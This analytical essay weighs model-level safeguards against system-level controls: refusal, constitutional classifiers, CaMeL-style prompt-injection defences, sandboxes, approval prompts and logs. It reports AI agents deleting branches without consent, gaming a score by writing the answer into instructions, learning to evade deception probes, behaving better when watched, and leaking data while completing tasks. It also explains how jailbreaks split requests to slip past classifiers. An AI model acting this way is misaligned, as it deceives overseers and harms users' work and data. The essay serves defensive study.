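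5. Effective defences therefore have to work where the missing facts are visible. An email scanner, for example, can check where a link leads.

Better training does not solve this problem. The phisher doesn't need a jailbreak, which tricks a model into breaking its own rules, because writing a persuasive email doesn't break any. Jailbreaks are a separate problem, which Narayanan and Kapoor thought developers might be able to fix.

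They make the same point about disinformation. A campaign could use even a model that never wrote a false sentence, by having it summarize news stories accurately and then adding the misleading context itself. Research they cite found that true but misleading content on social media increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false content did.

Their biological example is less convincing now. They argued that information about making pathogens was already on the internet, that the hard part was the laboratory work, and that most questions a bioterrorist would ask are ordinary biology. But *London Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), from the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, describes a March meeting where Patricia Paskov of RAND reported that models from late 2025 can reliably design DNA sequences for benchtop synthesis. FAR.AI's *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026) adds that the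 newest models match or beat human experts on many biology tests. These results suggest that a model now adds more to what a search engine offers than it did in 2024, though neither shows that a novice could grow or spread a pathogen.

Narayanan and Kapoor allow some exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so a model should refuse to make them. They also listed intimate images of adults made without consent, until a reader pointed out that this example supports their rule, since the model can't tell whether the person consented. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that refusing to make any nudes rules out some legitimate uses, but they would not accept a model that refused to write any emails. They also say their argument applies less strongly to accidents, bias and attacks that plant hidden instructions in what a model reads.

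### What they infer

Before releasing a model, companies pay red teams to attack it and look for weaknesses. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that asking a red team whether a model can be misused is pointless, because the answer is always yes. They want red teams to find out what attackers can newly do with the best models, such as automating a whole break-in from research to covering their tracks, so that defenders get an early warning. Developers have little reason to look hard for such uses, because a company that found one could not fix it within the model and would have to admit that it was knowingly releasing a tool for attackers. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want outsiders to lead this work, though they note that until recently much of the evidence on biological risk came from groups with the same few funders.

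The argument also narrows the difference between closed models and open-weight ones, which anyone can download. If the main defences are outside the model, a release should be judged by its marginal risk, the harm it makes possible beyond what people can already do. Narayanan, Kapoor and colleagues had judged this risk to be low for the automated detection of software flaws and substantial for sexual images made without consent. Narayanan and Kapoor see one clear advantage in closed models, which is that the company can review how customers used them. Judging an account after hundreds of requests, perhaps with a real attack as evidence, is much easier than judging one request as it arrives. They suggest requiring anyone who hosts a model to monitor and report misuse, and they are sceptical of rules that apply above a fixed amount of training compute.

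The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), also by Narayanan and Kapoor, addresses the obvious reply that the model could be shown more of the context. To judge a user's intentions well, a model would need extensive access to personal information. That would violate the principle of least privilege, under which a program gets only the access its task requires, and expose more data to theft. Narayanan and Kapoor also extend the argument from misuse to systems that go wrong by themselves, and see many options between trusting the model completely and having a person approve every action. These include audits, monitoring, reversible actions, and circuit breakers that stop a system when it crosses a limit. They still credit safety training with reducing harmful outputs, making chatbots commercially viable, and hindering casual misuse.

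In 2026 they returned to the policy question in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a reply to the writer Derek Thompson, who thinks AI is dangerous enough to justify restricting what companies can release. They answer that such restrictions would gain a few months at most, because open-weight models are only that far behind the leading ones. They would rather improve resilience, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA and helping hospitals and power grid operators find security flaws in their systems. But they now accept that AI may upset the balance between attackers and defenders, and that restricting access to the strongest models might help in the short run.

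### When refusal belongs in the model

In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe (2024) agreed with several of these points but not with the title of the piece he was answering. He thinks some safety measures make sense in the model, while others belong in the system or the place where people use it. Choosing between them takes skill, and a blanket rule for either side doesn't help.

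A simple calculation shows when he is right. Suppose a fraction q of the people who send a given request mean harm. Let H be the extra harm that one of them does with the answer, beyond what they could have done anyway, and let B be the value of the answer to each honest user. If the model can't tell the users apart, refusing is better than answering when

$$qH > (1-q)B$$

Suppose one in 1,000 requests for a persuasive email comes from a criminal, who does an extra $200 of damage with a better email, and each honest user gains $1. Refusing every request would prevent an average of 20 cents of harm per request but lose about $1 of value. In this example, the model should write the email and leave email scanners to catch the phishing.

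Now suppose someone asks for detailed instructions on making a dangerous virus spread more easily. Perhaps only one asker in 10,000 means harm, and the answer is worth $1,000 to each of the others. If a malicious asker would do an extra $100 million of harm on average, refusing prevents $10,000 of harm per request and costs about $1,000. The model should refuse, even though nearly everyone who asks is honest. Narayanan and Kapoor could object that this estimate of H is far too high, because an attacker would still have to do the laboratory work. Whether they are right is a question about biology, and the answer could change as models improve.

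O'Keefe's position holds in both cases. Few kinds of request are dangerous enough to justify a blanket refusal under this test, but those few may account for much of the worst harm. Research on removing knowledge from models supports a similar conclusion. At the Seoul workshop, Stella Biderman of the research group EleutherAI described filtering material on biological weapons out of a model's training data. She estimated that the method is suitable for little beyond chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, because most other dangerous knowledge is either too easy to reconstruct or too useful to remove.

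Moving the check out of the weights doesn't by itself help with the email, because a separate classifier that reads only the request has no more information than the model did. It would need something else, such as the account's history or the user's identity. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes letting only verified users see answers that could be used for good or harm. If verification cut the share of malicious askers in the virus example to one in a million, refusing a verified user would prevent only $100 of harm and still cost about $1,000. The model could then answer verified virologists and refuse everyone else. Verification also reveals less about a person than the personal data that Narayanan and Kapoor don't want models to have. The proposal is so far only a high-level framework, and a real version would have to deal with stolen accounts.

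### What engineers mean by safety

It makes sense to ask whether an aircraft is safe to fly, even though people can use it as a weapon. Engineers have worked on questions like this since about 1950, and many would agree that safety isn't a property of any single part.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, distinguishes safety from reliability. A part is reliable if it keeps doing what its specification requires, whereas a system is safe if it doesn't cause losses. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) illustrates the difference with the loss of the Mars Polar Lander. The spacecraft's software had to switch off the engines as soon as sensors on the legs detected the ground. Engineers expected the legs to set off the sensors when they unfolded too, but nobody had put this in the software's requirements. The software therefore took the signal for a landing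 and shut down the engines 40 metres up, even though both it and the sensors had worked as designed.

Software can also be safe in one system and dangerous in another. The guidance software caused no trouble in the Ariane 4 rocket, but when engineers reused it in the faster Ariane 5, that rocket exploded on its first flight.

The traditional way to analyse a system is to take it apart, estimate how often each part fails and combine the results. Leveson and Thomas say that this works only if each part behaves the same alone as in the whole, and if failures are random events with a measurable frequency. Software and people satisfy neither condition well. They describe safety as an emergent property, meaning that it arises from how the parts interact, so keeping a system safe requires controlling those interactions. For example, airlines would all like to land at Heathrow at five o'clock, but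 air traffic control keeps the aircraft apart even when that delays some of them.

### The method applied to a coding agent

System-Theoretic Process Analysis, the method in Leveson and Thomas's handbook, starts with losses, the outcomes that the people concerned refuse to accept. A hazard is a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss if outside conditions are bad enough. A constraint is a condition that must hold to prevent the hazard. The analyst then maps the controllers, which are the people, programs and institutions that enforce the constraints, and looks for ways their actions could lead to a loss.

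A partial analysis of a coding agent such as Claude Code might look like this:

| Loss | Hazard | Constraint | Possible controllers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmers lose work | One command can erase the only copy of work whose owner has not agreed | Erasure requires the owner's agreement or another copy | Code server, classifier, user |
| Passwords leak | A program that can read passwords can send data to any address | Programs that can read passwords can contact only approved addresses | Sandbox |
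| Outsiders suffer damage | Commands can change systems that the user has no authority over | Commands can change only the systems the task covers | Sandbox, access rules |
| Customers get faulty software | Untested code can reach the live product | Code passes tests and a review before release | Automatic tests, reviewer |

The list of hazards omits "the model misunderstands the user" because Leveson and Thomas would treat that as a possible cause of a hazard. An analyst who starts from one component's faults will overlook other ways the same loss could happen. Leveson and Thomas also keep specific solutions out of the constraints so that nobody settles on one too early.

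The branch deletion in Anthropic's incident log belongs in the top row. The agent was trying to carry out a vague request, and its tools ran the command correctly. As with the Mars lander, the failure came from how the parts interacted.

*Applying Systems Thinking to System Safety Requirements*, a set of slides based on Leveson's work, lists four ways a controller's action can become hazardous. The controller may fail to give a necessary command, as when a classifier doesn't block the deletion. It may give an unsafe command, as the agent did. It may act at the wrong time, as when a reviewer notices the problem a day late. Or it may stop too soon, as when a server keeps deleted branches for one week and the owner looks for them after two. Controllers choose actions based on a representation of the system, and accidents often happen when that representation is wrong. In this case, the agent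 wrongly treated the branches as unneeded.

One solution in the analysis has little to do with the model. If the server kept every deleted branch for several months, a deletion would only be an annoyance, whether it came from a confused agent, a careless programmer or a thief. This would take up some storage, but the agent could still do everything it did before. It wouldn't work for leaked passwords, because nobody can take back what a stranger has read. The system has to prevent the leak itself, which makes some loss of usefulness harder to avoid.

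### Upstream and downstream

If safety depends on use, it is hard to see what a developer means by calling a general-purpose model safe. David Manheim, who writes about AI risk, argues that the claim has no clear meaning. An engineer can certify a metal rod for a certain load, temperature range and number of years, but a language model has no such rating. Red teams check it for known faults, but not against a stated requirement, and nobody specifies where customers must not use it. Manheim concludes that a model released without such limits is unsafe.

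One reply to him is that a rod's strength doesn't depend on whether anyone has written a standard for it. That seems right, and it suggests narrowing his point to the claim that a model without a specified use may be harmless in practice, but nobody has good grounds for saying so.

*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025), by three safety engineers at the University of York, looks for a way to connect the two kinds of work. "Upstream" safety is the testing of capabilities and adding of safeguards that developers of general models do before anyone has chosen an application. "Downstream" safety is the older practice of analysing a product where people will use it. In the paper's example, the same humanoid robot needs limits on its force in a care home, where it handles frail people, while in a factory the most important control may be a way to switch off its autonomy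 before maintenance staff approach.

Engineers sometimes analyse the safety of a part without knowing how it will be used. Car makers have a standard for this, but McDermid and colleagues report that it is difficult even for an electric motor. One design may have a motor on each wheel and another a single motor on the rear axle, so analysts must consider every arrangement. A language model has far more possible uses than a motor.

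They apply the same reasoning to the numbers that developers publish. In tests, attempts to get around a model's safeguards have succeeded tens of percent of the time, while engineers of dangerous machinery may aim for one unsafe failure in a million hours or operations. Even with so large a gap, we can't judge whether the risk is acceptable without knowing what the model controls. A jailbroken homework assistant may produce something offensive, but one wrong instruction to a hospital's syringe pump could kill someone.

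Upstream work can still help the downstream engineer. For example, developers know that models perform worse when conditions differ from those in their training data. The maker of a self-driving car can therefore ask whether road signs in Germany differ in meaning or size from those in France. McDermid and colleagues want upstream and downstream evidence combined in one safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. A shipping regulator could then judge an AI system that plans voyages, while a national AI regulator dealt with dangers common to many industries.

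AI may be an unreliable safeguard for other AI, because models trained on the same data may share a weakness and fail together, which engineers call a common mode failure. If three safeguards each miss one attack in 100 and their mistakes are independent, all three will miss only one attack in a million. But if one attack in 1,000 exploits a weakness they share, the system will let through at least one in 1,000, and an attacker who finds the weakness can use it every time.

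### Turning AI safety into an engineering discipline

Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, told the London workshop in March 2026 that the AI safety field already has workable tools but mostly fails to use them. He thinks the main thing missing is a standard, because companies and governments can't hold one another accountable without a shared definition of a safe system. He borrowed three criteria from civil and nuclear engineering: assurance, auditability and efficiency. Roughly, there should be good evidence that a system is safe, outsiders should be able to check it, and the standard should be efficient enough for people to adopt. The efficiency criterion makes a low alignment tax part of the definition of good safety work.

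At the Seoul workshop in July, Gleave said engineers might meet such a standard by building systems from parts they can test separately, predicting how each safety measure will perform, and looking inside the model as well as at its output. He wants the standard to give more than 99% confidence that a system is safe, which is different from the system acting safely 99% of the time. An agent that took 1,000 actions a day and got 99% of them right would still make ten mistakes a day.

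Confidence of that kind takes a lot of testing when failures are rare. If a system fails with probability p on each task, the chance of seeing no failures in n tasks is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 99% confident that p is below one in a million, a tester needs to run about 4.6 million tasks typical of real use without a failure. Gleave says that there are benchmarks for how well a model writes code but none for how often it will destroy a company's live database. He also says that developers can improve capability with more data and computing power but can't yet improve reliability that way.

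Other speakers in Seoul gave examples of what current measurements miss:

- Stephan Rabanser of Princeton proposed measuring agents on consistency, robustness, predictability and operational safety, as well as accuracy. On his tests, accuracy has climbed steadily over recent generations of models while reliability has stayed nearly flat. The models now cope well with faulty tools, but rewording a request can still throw them off.
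- Noam Brown of OpenAI described a cyber test on which GPT-5.5 scored 82% and its predecessor 79%. The older model had spent longer thinking, which hid a large improvement. A model that looks harmless in a cheap test may be dangerous when someone pays for more computing time.
- Myuhng-Joo Kim of Korea's AI safety institute reported a joint study with Singapore in which agents could complete a task perfectly while leaking sensitive data. A test that scores only the finished task would count this as a success.
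- Samuel Simko of EuroSafeAI found that models that behave well alone can escalate a conflict, such as a simulated arms race, when they interact with each other.

The last two results directly support Leveson's view, since the danger appears only when the model has data to leak or other models to compete with. FAR.AI's red team now rarely breaks through all the safeguards on the best proprietary models, but it often finds that only one layer has held. From outside, such a system looks as safe as one in which all the layers work.

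### A bridge does not plan

An obvious weakness of the comparison with engineering is that an AI agent pursuing a goal may look for gaps in whatever stands in its way, which wind acting on a bridge does not do. Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT gave a small example in Seoul. He asked a coding agent to improve the instructions for a program that solved planning puzzles, and the agent wrote the answer into the instructions. The agent need not have been malicious to do this. It searched for a way to score well and found one that its user hadn't thought to rule out.

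Some safety tools may stop working when models are trained against them. Chris Cundy of FAR.AI studied probes, which read a model's internal activity for signs of, say, deception. He found that penalising a model more heavily whenever a probe caught it mostly taught the model to evade detection, although at some settings it did produce honest work. Lu Wang of the University of Michigan found that models follow a developer's instructions more often as the stated chance of being watched goes up. Iulian Serban of the research organisation LawZero concludes that developers can't patch or steer present models into safety, because the danger lies in building systems that pursue goals. His group is trying to build a system that only reasons and answers questions. He admits that this assumes, without proof, that intelligence can exist without goals.

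Leveson's safety engineering method covers deliberate harm as well as forces without intent, such as wind. *A True Sociotechnical Approach to Safety in Complex Systems* counts intentional losses as safety failures, and many of the systems she studies contain people and companies with their own aims, including airlines that want the best landing slots. A constraint that holds in the worst case holds regardless of why someone tries to break it. For example, a sandbox with no network connection, if it works as designed, stops both a confused agent and a scheming one from sending out passwords.

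Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar argument in their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They accept that AI capabilities will probably keep growing, but they would prevent very capable systems from gaining power. People who fear superintelligence expect such systems to gain power regardless, and so concentrate on giving them good aims. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem in which defenders have an advantage, because they can examine the model's internals and use several layers of protection. They also expect organisations to give an agent important decisions only after it has proved itself on less important ones. The forum post *AI is not normal technology* objects that their broader case relies on a bad inference, since AI won't necessarily remain like earlier technologies just because its effects may arrive gradually at first.

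Wang's result is a problem for the idea that agents can earn trust through good conduct. If a model behaves better when it expects to be watched, its record during a closely watched trial is weaker evidence of how it will behave later. Cundy's result also weakens the advantage of inspecting a model's internals, at least when developers train the model against the same probe they later rely on. These results favor controls that don't require anyone to read the agent's intentions. For example, a backup is still useful against a dishonest agent if the agent can't reach it. But the engineer has to be right about what the agent can reach, and a more capable agent is more likely to find a route the engineer missed.

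Yinpeng Dong of Tsinghua University told the Seoul workshop that loss of control requires a combination of a misaligned goal, the capability to do harm and the ability to evade oversight. A company can limit the harm an agent can do by restricting its permissions, and can make evasion harder with better monitoring. The goal comes mainly from training, so the model's properties matter most where an agent needs broad permissions to do its job and nobody can check all of its work.

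## How do deployment controls work, and what do they cost in usefulness?

Limiting what an agent can access and checking what it does both hinder some legitimate work, by an amount that depends on the control. A classifier may block a student's chemistry question, a permission prompt takes up a programmer's time, and a system that stops an agent from following strangers' instructions can also stop it from finishing its task. Researchers have measured several of these losses in usefulness, but rarely in the same way.

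### Classifiers on questions and answers

Anthropic has published detailed figures on the classifiers it built to stop its models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The original design comes from Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*. The "constitution" is a list of rules in plain English. For chemical weapons, the rules permit explaining high-school chemistry but forbid help with purifying restricted chemicals. The team turned the rules into classifiers in four steps:

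1. A model without safety training writes questions and answers that cover both the permitted and the forbidden topics.
2. Software translates and rephrases these examples and adds imitations of known attacks, so that the classifiers learn to recognise the subject in many forms.
3. The team adds ordinary harmless conversations to keep false alarms down.
4. They train one classifier to read the user's message and another to read the model's answer.

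As the model writes, the output classifier estimates after each word fragment how likely the whole answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes the developer's threshold, the answer stops there. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also cuts off more harmless answers.

Sharma and colleagues were mainly worried about universal jailbreaks, which are attacks that work on most questions in a subject. An attack that works only once would not much help an untrained person who wanted to make a weapon, because that person would need many detailed answers and couldn't tell which of them were wrong.

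In automated tests with attacks that the classifiers had not seen in training, the guarded model refused over 95% of the attempts, compared with 14% without classifiers. The system refused an extra 0.38% of real traffic and took 23.7% more computing power to run. The team also tested an earlier prototype, which refused far more harmless requests, by inviting 405 people to try to get answers to ten forbidden questions, with up to $15,000 for success. In an estimated 3,000 hours or more of attempts, nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. One apparent success came from a fault in the software around the classifier, which let through a short stretch of text after the classifier had flagged it. Anthropic has since written that a bug bounty turned up one universal jailbreak.

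The classifiers also had a design weakness: they judged questions and answers separately, and attackers found ways to make each look harmless on its own. These attacks also make the model's answers less accurate. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that two of them lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a test of graduate-level science from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%, respectively. The large difference between the two attacks worried the researchers because it suggested that someone could find an attack that did less damage to the answers.

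Their solution was an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the question. It was harder to fool but took 50% more computing power than the older pair. They then put a check that needs little computing power in front of it. In the final version, this check is a probe, which takes numbers the model already produces as it writes, multiplies them by learned weights and adds up the results. For one open model from Google, they calculated that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per word fragment, while even a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion. The probe sends suspicious exchanges to a full classifier, and the system combines both scores to decide whether to block them.

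Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs. They counted an attack as high-risk if it got useful answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| Design | Added computing cost (older design = 100%) | High-risk attacks found per 1,000 attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150% | 0.009 | 0.038% |
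| Cheap classifier, then a better one | 27.8% | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The final system saves a lot of computing power. Anthropic estimates that it needs roughly 1% as much as running Claude Opus 4 does.

Anthropic reports that refusals fell 87%, from the original 0.38% of traffic to 0.05%. Much of the progress since 2025 seems to have come from better training or a different threshold rather than from the probe. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design, it refused 0.073% of traffic, so the final design refused only about a third less. The two intermediate designs refused less than the final one.

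The security figures are based on very few successful attacks. Testers found 13 high-risk attacks on the older design in 695,000 attempts, and one on the final design in 198,000. If the final design were only as strong as the older one, testers would find an average of 3.7 such attacks in 198,000 attempts, and would have about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The tests also had different bounty rules, and the designs guarded different models. The final design is probably more secure, but the table doesn't establish that it is nearly four times more secure. Experts working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the two-classifier cascade, with a lot of effort and automated tools.

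### Why most alarms are false

When harmful requests are rare, a classifier with a false-alarm rate of only 0.4% can flag far more harmless requests than harmful ones. Suppose a company receives 10 million requests, of which 100 are harmful. If the classifier catches 95 of the harmful requests, it would also flag about 40,000 harmless ones.

| | 0.4% false alarms | 0.05% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
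| Harmless requests blocked | about 40,000 | about 5,000 |
| Harmful requests blocked | 95 | 95 |
| Harmful share of everything blocked | 0.24% | 1.9% |

Even the better classifier is wrong about 98% of the time when it blocks something. This follows from the numbers of people involved. If a fraction q of requests is harmful, the classifier catches a fraction d of those and wrongly flags a fraction f of the rest, then the chance that a flagged request is harmful is

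$$\frac{dq}{dq + f(1-q)}$$

When q is one in 100,000, the second term in the denominator is far larger than the first unless f is tiny.

Whether this is acceptable depends on how serious the harm is. If every wrongly blocked request costs its user $5 in wasted time, stopping one harmful request costs about $2,100 with the worse classifier and $260 with the better one. Either amount is very little to prevent help with a biological weapon, but far too much to prevent a minor harm such as a rude poem. Classifiers this strict make sense for the same few subjects on which a model should refuse outright.

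The example also shows why checking in two stages helps. In a month of real traffic, Anthropic's probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier. In the example, this would be 550,000 exchanges, and refusing them all would ruin the product. Because the classifier blocks only about 5,000, the probe can be set to flag exchanges even on weak evidence.

The false alarms are unlikely to be spread evenly across users. Cunningham and colleagues noticed that the probe alone flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did. A microbiologist may therefore have harmless requests flagged every week, which an average over all traffic would not show. These classifiers also do nothing about phishing, because their rules cover only weapons.

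### Keeping instructions apart from data

Attacks on an agent often come from someone other than its user. In prompt injection, a web page, email or file that the agent reads contains text meant to make it do something its user never asked for. Classifiers can catch some of these attacks, but a language model receives both its user's instructions and a stranger's web page as text, and has no completely reliable way of distinguishing the instructions it should follow.

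CaMeL, a design that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, separates the two outside the model. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its parts. A privileged model sees the user's request and writes a plan. A quarantined model reads the untrusted material but has no tools, so it can't act on anything it reads. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, carries out the plan, tracks where every piece of data came from and checks a set of rules before each action.

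Suppose a user asks an agent to send a summary of Tuesday's minutes to Priya. The privileged model plans to fetch the minutes, have the quarantined model summarise them, look up Priya's address and send the summary. It never reads the minutes itself. If someone has hidden an instruction in them to send the company's accounts elsewhere, that instruction can do no more than corrupt the summary, because the plan is already fixed and the interpreter won't accept a recipient that came from the minutes.

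The rules rely on labels, as Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) explain in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*. Data is labelled trusted or untrusted, and anything made from both is labelled untrusted. Labels also record who may read the data. If Ana, Ben and Cho may read one document and Ben, Cho and Dev may read another, only Ben and Cho may receive a summary of the two. The software allows an action if the labels on its inputs satisfy the rule for that action. Otherwise it blocks the action or asks a person. If the labels and rules are right, the protection is guaranteed, whereas a classifier can only make it probable.

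It is less clear how much work the agent can still do. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* says that CaMeL stopped nearly all injection attacks in AgentDojo, a standard set of office-type tasks, with "comparable" task performance. Kolluri and colleagues report that defences of this kind lower task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%. These findings could both be true, since 30% is a maximum, but someone deciding whether to use such a system would want to know which result to expect.

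Kolluri and colleagues also think the usual comparison is unfair. The defended agent has to finish with no human help, while the undefended agent gets credit for every task even though, in a real product, it would stop to ask permission before each risky step. They propose counting those interruptions. TCR@k is the share of tasks an agent completes with at most k human approvals per task:

$$\text{TCR@}k = \frac{\text{tasks completed with at most } k \text{ approvals}}{\text{all tasks}}$$

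If a defended agent can complete eight tasks out of ten, six of them might need no approval, one might need one and another might need three. The agent would then complete 60% of tasks with no approvals (TCR@0), 70% with at most one per task (TCR@1) and 80% with at most three (TCR@3). An undefended agent that also completes eight will score 20 points above the defended agent's TCR@0 if the test ignores approvals, though it may have needed a dozen approvals to be used safely.

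By this measure the defence looks much better. On AgentDojo, basic labelling cut approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 without reducing the number of tasks completed. Kolluri and colleagues also built Prudentia, an agent that takes the rules into account when planning, which cut approvals by a factor of up to 1.9. Prudentia can also ask the user to vouch for a document once, so the user can approve a harmless email that lists ten jobs for the agent instead of approving ten actions. This saves time, but a user who vouches for a poisoned email lets through everything in it. The measure assumes that users would approve the actions in a successful run, so it counts how often they are interrupted, not how well they decide.

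AgentDojo may also be too easy. *AgentDyn* (2026) tested nine defences on 60 new tasks in which the agent has to change its plan as it goes and follow some helpful instructions it finds along the way, such as a setup guide on a website. Several defences failed to stop attacks, and most of the others blocked too much legitimate work. Designs that depend on an initial plan, including CaMeL, lost a great deal of usefulness. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports that, in those tests, CaMeL allowed no successful attacks and completed no tasks on any model, which makes it safe in the same way as OpenAI's example of a model that refuses everything. Part of this result may come from the rules used in the tests rather than CaMeL's design, because CaMeL needs extensive rules written for each set of tools.

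*ROPE* (2026) reports that an agent using another defence, PFI, completed only a third as many AgentDyn tasks as an undefended agent. It attributes this to PFI's fixed boundary between trusted and untrusted sources. If a user says "follow the steps in this guide", the guide should count as trusted for that task but not for the next one. The paper's own defence sets the boundary from each request, and the paper reports that this recovers the usefulness that a fixed boundary loses.

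*INFUSE* (2026) contains the least favourable results for controls outside the model. Its researchers built a gate, based on CaMeL's principle, to check the commands an agent tried to run, but it made no clear difference to the rate of successful attacks. Progent, which limits an agent's tools by policy, didn't clearly help either, and it cut usefulness by 64–75% on three of the four models where usefulness was measured. Only a defence trained into the model measurably improved security. The researchers adapted both outside controls to a command line and did not rebuild CaMeL in full, so the results are about partial versions. But a company that adds a few rules to its existing agent would also be using a partial version, and it should not expect the full design's guarantee.

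The full design still leaves gaps. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that controls on an agent's actions don't stop it from giving a person a misleading summary that the person then believes. CaMeL's developers showed that some information can still leak indirectly. Many ordinary jobs also require an agent to act on what a stranger wrote, such as adding a meeting to a calendar because an email proposed it, and the current solution for those jobs is to ask the user.

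### Why people approve nearly everything

Asking the user is the oldest control and the easiest to add. In principle it catches any kind of mistake, including ones no engineer foresaw, because the user knows what they wanted.

In practice, users approve 97% of what a coding agent proposes, according to Anthropic. That doesn't prove they are careless, since most proposals are fine and an attentive user would approve those too. Better evidence of carelessness comes from a test in which people caught only 13.6% of planted dangerous commands.

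Approving prompts without reading them can be a sensible choice. Suppose a programmer sees 100 prompts a day, one in 2,000 prompts is dangerous, and reading one properly takes 15 seconds. Reading them all would take 25 minutes a day, and a dangerous command would appear once every 20 working days, so the programmer would spend more than eight hours reading for each one. If the typical accident destroys an hour's work, reading every prompt takes more time than it saves. Clicking yes without reading is a terrible choice if the accident erases the company's customer records, but the prompts for the two commands can look much alike.

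People also learn from experience to approve commands without reading them. Someone who does this for 1,900 harmless commands saves nearly eight hours and suffers no harm. Anthropic calls the result "approval fatigue". A careful attacker can exploit this by making a harmful action look routine, so *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* treats the approving human as another target.

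Each unnecessary approval prompt takes the user's time and makes them less likely to read the next one, so adding prompts can make a system both slower and less safe. The main way to improve human approval is to request it less often.

### Sandboxes and least privilege

A sandbox reduces the number of permission prompts by limiting in advance what an agent can do. In Anthropic's sandbox for Claude Code, the operating system enforces two limits. By default, file isolation lets the agent's commands change files only in the current project's folder. Network isolation lets them contact only approved servers, and the user gets a prompt if the agent tries a new one. Both limits also apply to any program a command starts.

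Each boundary depends on the other. An agent that can reach any server could send out a password it has read, and one that can change any file could alter the settings that keep it off the network. With both boundaries in place, an injected instruction may still mislead the agent, but the agent can do much less damage.

In Anthropic's own use, sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84%. For the programmer in the example, this would leave 16 prompts a day. If the sandbox removed only harmless ones, one prompt in 320 would be dangerous instead of one in 2,000, and reading them all carefully would take four minutes a day instead of 25, so people might actually do it. The 84% comes from the company's own engineers, though, and it doesn't show how many accidents the sandbox prevented or how many tasks it made harder.

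Least privilege goes further by keeping valuable things out of the agent's reach. When Claude Code runs on Anthropic's servers, the user's real password for the code-hosting site GitHub never enters the sandbox. The agent gets a limited substitute. A separate program checks each request, for example to confirm that code is going only to the agreed branch, and then attaches the real password. A hijacked agent therefore can't steal it. The control takes engineering work to build, but it barely reduces usefulness for this task because the agent can still deliver its code.

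Sandboxing an agent is harder when its task is broader. An agent searching the web needs to contact servers that nobody listed beforehand, and one repairing a project must be able to change it. Anthropic warns that any sandbox with network access can still leak what the agent can read, and that an agent with permission to change a project's code can also damage it. The built-in sandbox also covers only commands, while the agent's own file tools and some added tools run directly on the user's computer. To sandbox everything, users have to run the whole program in a container or a virtual machine, which takes more work to set up.

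Wei (2026), in *Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses*, examined the source code and technical documents of 70 publicly available agent projects. Projects that ran agents in more strongly isolated environments also tended to have more structured rules about what agents could do. Many projects used some isolation, but few kept audit records good enough for demanding uses.

One plausible explanation is that sandboxes and written rules both support autonomy, since isolation makes it reasonable to let an agent work alone, and the agent then needs written rules because nobody is there to answer its questions. But Wei only recorded which features appear together, and large companies may demand both whatever their agents are allowed to do. Wei also rejects the assumption that more capable projects automatically have more mature governance, so builders don't seem to add these controls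 routinely as their agents improve.

### Access tiers, logs and rollback

The remaining controls mostly operate before the agent starts or after it has finished. They tend to interrupt people less, and there are fewer public measurements of them.

Access tiers let selected customers or verified professionals use what the public can't, which can remove many of a classifier's false alarms. Suppose 3,000 of the 5,000 wrongly blocked requests in the earlier example came from biologists at known institutions. Exempting them would leave 2,000. Tiers don't help people who can't prove who they are, such as some students or independent researchers, and everyone who applies has to fill in forms. Tiers also do little to prevent mistakes by a trusted customer's agent.

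Logs record what users and agents did. They don't block anything, so they don't directly reduce usefulness, although they take up storage and expose users' data to anyone who can read them. The advantage Narayanan and Kapoor saw in reviewing whole accounts can be large. Suppose each attempt to get past a classifier has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. An attacker who can make 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If the classifier flags every failed attempt and the company closes the account after five flags, the chance falls to about 0.5%.

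At a false-alarm rate of 0.05%, fewer than 2 in 10,000 harmless users who each send 1,000 requests would get five or more flags. That assumes the false alarms are independent, which they won't be for the microbiologist. A person should review those cases, because automatic account closures would affect the same people refusals already hurt most.

The attacker can also open another account. Tiers and logs therefore complement each other, because closing an account hinders an attacker far more when an institution must vouch for the owner of a new one than when creating one takes a minute.

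Rollback means restoring things to how they were before the agent acted. For example, a server that keeps deleted branches can restore one that an agent deleted. A programmer with good backups that the agent can't reach can let it edit freely and undo whatever goes wrong. Rollback takes storage and somewhat delays permanent deletion, and people lose work if they build on a bad change before noticing it. It can't recover a payment that the recipient has already spent or make a leaked password secret again.

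### Layers that share a flaw

No control on this list is good enough alone, so companies combine several. Sharma and colleagues compare their layers to slices of Swiss cheese, because one layer usually covers the holes in another. If three layers each miss 10% of attacks and their misses are independent, 0.1% of attacks get past all three.

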